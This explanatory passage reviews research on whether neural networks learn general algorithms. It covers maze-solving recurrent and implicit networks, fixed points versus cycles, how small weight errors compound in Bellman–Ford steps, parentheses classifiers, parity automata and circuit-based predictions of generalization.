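In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) varied several properties of the input to two networks that other researchers had published in 2022. Each network takes a picture of a maze and outputs a picture of the path. DT-Net is a recurrent network, which applies the same block of layers to its internal state many times. PI-Net is an implicit network, which searches for a *fixed point*, a state that its block of layers leaves unchanged.

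Both networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, in which the starting square always had exactly one open neighbour. An answer counted as correct only if it showed a shortest valid path.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 × 99 | 100% | nearly perfect up to 59 × 59, then lower |
| 9 × 9, start with several neighbours | 72% | 94% |
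| With loops | falls rapidly as loops increase | falls rapidly as loops increase |

DT-Net needed up to 3,000 iterations for the largest mazes. It solved every 99 × 99 test maze, which is impressive even with only 100 mazes of each size. But success on larger mazes does not show that DT-Net had learned to solve mazes in general. Moving the start to a square with more than one exit, which makes little difference to a person, caused errors in more than a quarter of the small mazes. Extra iterations did not help with these mazes or with mazes that contained loops.

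The errors on mazes with loops are nevertheless evidence that DT-Net learned something close to an algorithm. *Dead-end filling* solves a maze by repeatedly blocking every dead end except the start and the target until no others remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the path. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never blocks it, and the loop stays in the answer.

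DT-Net made the same mistake. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two outputs were identical in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. PI-Net's outputs often looked similar but had pieces missing.

However, dead-end filling also works when the start has several neighbours, whereas DT-Net failed on some of these mazes. The share of failures rose with the number of neighbours at the start but stayed about the same as the mazes grew. Since longer paths did not add to the failures, the cause is probably how the network handles the start rather than errors that build up along the path. Knutson and colleagues consider it uncertain whether either network truly learned an algorithm. DT-Net can reasonably be described as approximating a general algorithm for the kind of maze it was trained on, where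 the starting square has one exit and there are no loops.

Knutson and colleagues trained new versions of DT-Net and a simpler implicit network on 9 × 9 mazes, some of which had loops. Even a very small number of loops in the training data greatly improved accuracy across all the test mazes. But the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer resembled those of any algorithm the researchers could identify.

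Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. That would explain the result, because loops in the training mazes rule out dead-end filling, so the network has to learn something more complicated. The average over all the test mazes went up, so reporting only that would have hidden the drop in performance.

### Fixed points and cycles

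Once Bellman–Ford has found all the shortest distances, further steps change nothing. One might therefore expect the internal state of a network that has learned an algorithm to stop changing too. The researchers who introduced DT-Net had suggested that this explained its success.

To check this, Knutson and colleagues ran both networks for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400. They used topological data analysis, which can count the clusters and loops in a set of points. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point. DT-Net did so on only 15 of 100 9 × 9 mazes, and on none of the mazes from 19 × 19 to 59 × 59. On most mazes it kept alternating between two states, and on a few it moved back and forth between two loops of states.

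This made no difference to accuracy. DT-Net solved every maze of the kind it was trained on, while PI-Net settled at a fixed point on all the 69 × 69 mazes but did not solve them all. The internal state has many more dimensions than the output, so two different states can produce the same picture. So a network can extrapolate without settling, or settle on a wrong answer. A program that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop DT-Net on most mazes, even after it had reached the correct answer.

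### Failure with the right structure

A network can have exactly the right structure for an algorithm and still fail because its weights are slightly off. Suppose a GNN with min aggregation has learned the Bellman–Ford step, except that it multiplies each result by 1.02. On a path whose edges all have weight 1, the distance estimate changes from one node to the next by

$$h \leftarrow 1.02\,(h+1)$$

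The estimate starts at 0 at the source and reaches 51 × (1.02ᵏ − 1) after k edges. The table also shows the results for a factor of 0.98.

| Edges from the source | Correct distance | Factor 1.02 | Factor 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 86.3 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 318.5 | 42.5 |

A 2% overestimate at each step grows to 12% after 10 steps and 73% after 50. With a factor of 0.98 instead, the estimate never exceeds 49, however long the path is. Changing that factor to 1 would make the network correct at every length, although someone who saw only its outputs might think it had memorized short distances and could not count any further.

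In both cases the error grows smoothly. A network that had stored a separate answer for each length up to 20 could be exactly right at 20 and wrong by any amount at 21. Such an abrupt error is better evidence of memorization than a gradual drift is.

The distinction is less clear when the output is a choice instead of a number. Suppose a ten-edge path has a total length of 10, and a direct edge of weight 10.5 joins its two ends. With the factor 1.02, the network computes a length of 10.71 for the direct edge and 11.17 for the path, so it outputs the direct edge even though the path is shorter. A test that scores only the route would record an abrupt failure, although the computed distances had drifted gradually.

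A network that has learned the wrong rule can also make smooth errors, as when a ReLU network trained on x² continues the curve as a straight line outside its training range. A smooth error therefore supports the explanation that a network learned the right rule with slightly wrong weights only if the error follows the curve those weights predict.

### A general rule for a different task

Failure can also mean that a network learned a general rule other than the one the researchers intended. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The valid strings in training were properly nested, and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by just comparing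 the two counts.

All the networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. Some networks followed the nesting rule and rejected these strings, others followed the counting rule and accepted them, and a small third group judged them by their first symbol.

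The networks that count score close to 0% if nesting is the correct rule. But counting is also a general rule, and the training data gave no reason to prefer nesting. Only the third group used a crude heuristic, judging a string by its first symbol. It did so only on the unfamiliar strings, since this heuristic would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the network had learned to suppress it on familiar inputs. All the networks in this group had one layer and had been trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights.

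### What researchers found inside the networks

For one simple task, the evidence from inside the network that it learned a general algorithm is unusually complete. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to read a string of bits and report after each bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The training strings had at most 10 bits, but some networks were still correct on strings of 10,000 bits.

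To see why, the researchers treated the vector of activations after each string as a state. Two strings that lead to the same vector count as one state, because the network will treat every continuation of them the same way. Early in training, the states formed a tree with a separate branch for each string. After the network had fitted the training data, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, with fixed transitions between them. At that point, the network began to work on strings of every length.

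van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by the smoothness of the network. If two nearby states require the same outputs from then on, gradient descent can correct one of them by moving it towards the other. Their theory predicts that only such states merge, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment did require the same outputs. It also predicts that mergers need enough training data and small initial weights.

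A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states, and one can verify it completely. The simplest automaton for this task has two states, "even" and "odd". By a standard theorem, if an automaton with n states gives the same outputs as this one on all strings of up to n bits, it does so on strings of any length. This guarantee applies to the network only if the merged states are identical, because a tiny difference between them could grow over a long string. The tests on 10,000 bits suggest that no such difference grew. The same check doesn't work for Bellman–Ford when distances can grow without limit, because the algorithm then has infinitely many possible states.

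For the parentheses, Li and colleagues asked whether a network's internals could predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more parentheses have closed than opened. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. But a head can predict the rule without helping to carry it out. When the researchers forced the attention to be uniform, networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, while those with another type became better at it.

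### Comparing circuits across image styles

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to make such predictions for image classifiers. Their method extracts a circuit for each class in each style of image, for example one for dogs in photographs and one for dogs in paintings. It then rates the similarity of two circuits from 0 to 1 by comparing the structure of their connections. The *circuit alignment score* is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

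The main experiment used 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularization. The researchers trained each classifier on three of the four styles in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested it on the fourth. They also used two larger collections. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the networks matched their ranking by accuracy on the new style, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

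| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between networks on the new images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of activations (SVCCA) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of activations (RSA) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

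Circuit alignment did best, but the most important comparison is with accuracy on familiar styles, which is much easier to measure. On the cartoons in PACS, finding the best network would have required testing the top five by circuit alignment, or the top seven by familiar accuracy. One related method reached 0.98 on PACS, but it needs data from outside the training styles. Banerjee and colleagues describe their own method as using only the weights, although it also needs images in the familiar styles and some additional training to extract the circuits.

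Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They prove that with more styles, the ranking by measured score approaches the ranking by true average score, but they assume that the ranking by true average score matches the ranking by accuracy. To support this assumption, they argue that a perfectly accurate network must have more similar circuits for the same class than for different classes. The proof shows only that circuits for the same class share some part and that circuits for different classes are not identical. The circuits for photographs of dogs and photographs of horses could still be more alike than the circuits for photographs of dogs and sketches of dogs.

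The results also concern extrapolation to longer computations or larger numbers, on tasks where a known algorithm defines the right answer. They don't cover changes such as the one from photographs to sketches. A stable circuit can also be consistently wrong, as DT-Net probably was when it applied the same procedure to mazes with and without loops.

Arithmetic in language models is closer to an algorithmic task. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each format, they identified the 1% of internal units that contributed most to the answer. Models whose units for digits and English words overlapped more were more accurate on the English sums (correlation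 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

If a model hardly used the units it uses for sums in digits when given a sum in words, its answer was almost always wrong, but if it did use them, the answer could still be right or wrong. In one model, uncertainty about the next token was about as good a predictor as use of these units in English, and a better one in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues show that a model reuses the same units, but acknowledge that they do not know which procedure those units carry out. It could be an algorithm or a set of heuristics.

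### Evidence that would separate the cases

Tests are more informative when they independently vary several properties chosen to suit the algorithm. For shortest paths, these include the number of nodes, the number of edges on the best route, the range of the weights and the density of the graph. Some tests don't require computing new answers. For example, multiplying every weight by 100 should not change the best routes or which nodes are reachable. Checking reachability after this scaling would probably have exposed the shortcut in *MINAR*.

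If a network fails, its modules may show why. In the example with the factor 1.02, one can feed the message module various distances and edge weights and measure how much its output rises when each input rises by 1. If the slopes are 1.02 at both small and large distances, the estimate after 50 edges should be 86. If the network outputs about 86, slightly wrong weights explain the whole failure. If the slope is 1.02 at a distance of 5 but 0.7 at 500, the module has learned a nonlinear function and does not compute the Bellman–Ford step at that scale. In a network with several layers, one must combine the slopes along each route, because Nerem and colleagues showed that one layer can store a multiple of the distance and a later one can scale it back.

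Researchers can also replace a learned module with an exact version of the step it performs and run the network again. If the errors disappear, the module caused them and the rest of the network works. Any errors that remain come from another part, such as the rule for when to stop. In Mohsenvand's experiment on finding the largest item, replacing a soft count with an exact one removed almost all the errors.

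Researchers can also remove every connection except those thought to carry out the algorithm. In a network trained only on Bellman–Ford, *MINAR* found a circuit of ten connections, the number that Nerem and colleagues had predicted. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.055, compared with 0.058 for the full network. Removing the circuit raised the network's error to almost 22,000. This is strong evidence that the network used these ten connections to compute its answers.

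The full network extrapolated well after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the same ten connections did not work alone until about epoch 3,000. At the earlier stage, the network used a larger circuit, which training later reduced. So the absence of the simplest possible circuit is not evidence that a network lacks the algorithm.

Such interventions should use unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, because a part that seems unnecessary within the training range may be essential outside it. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The correlation between the two effects across the networks was only 0.24.
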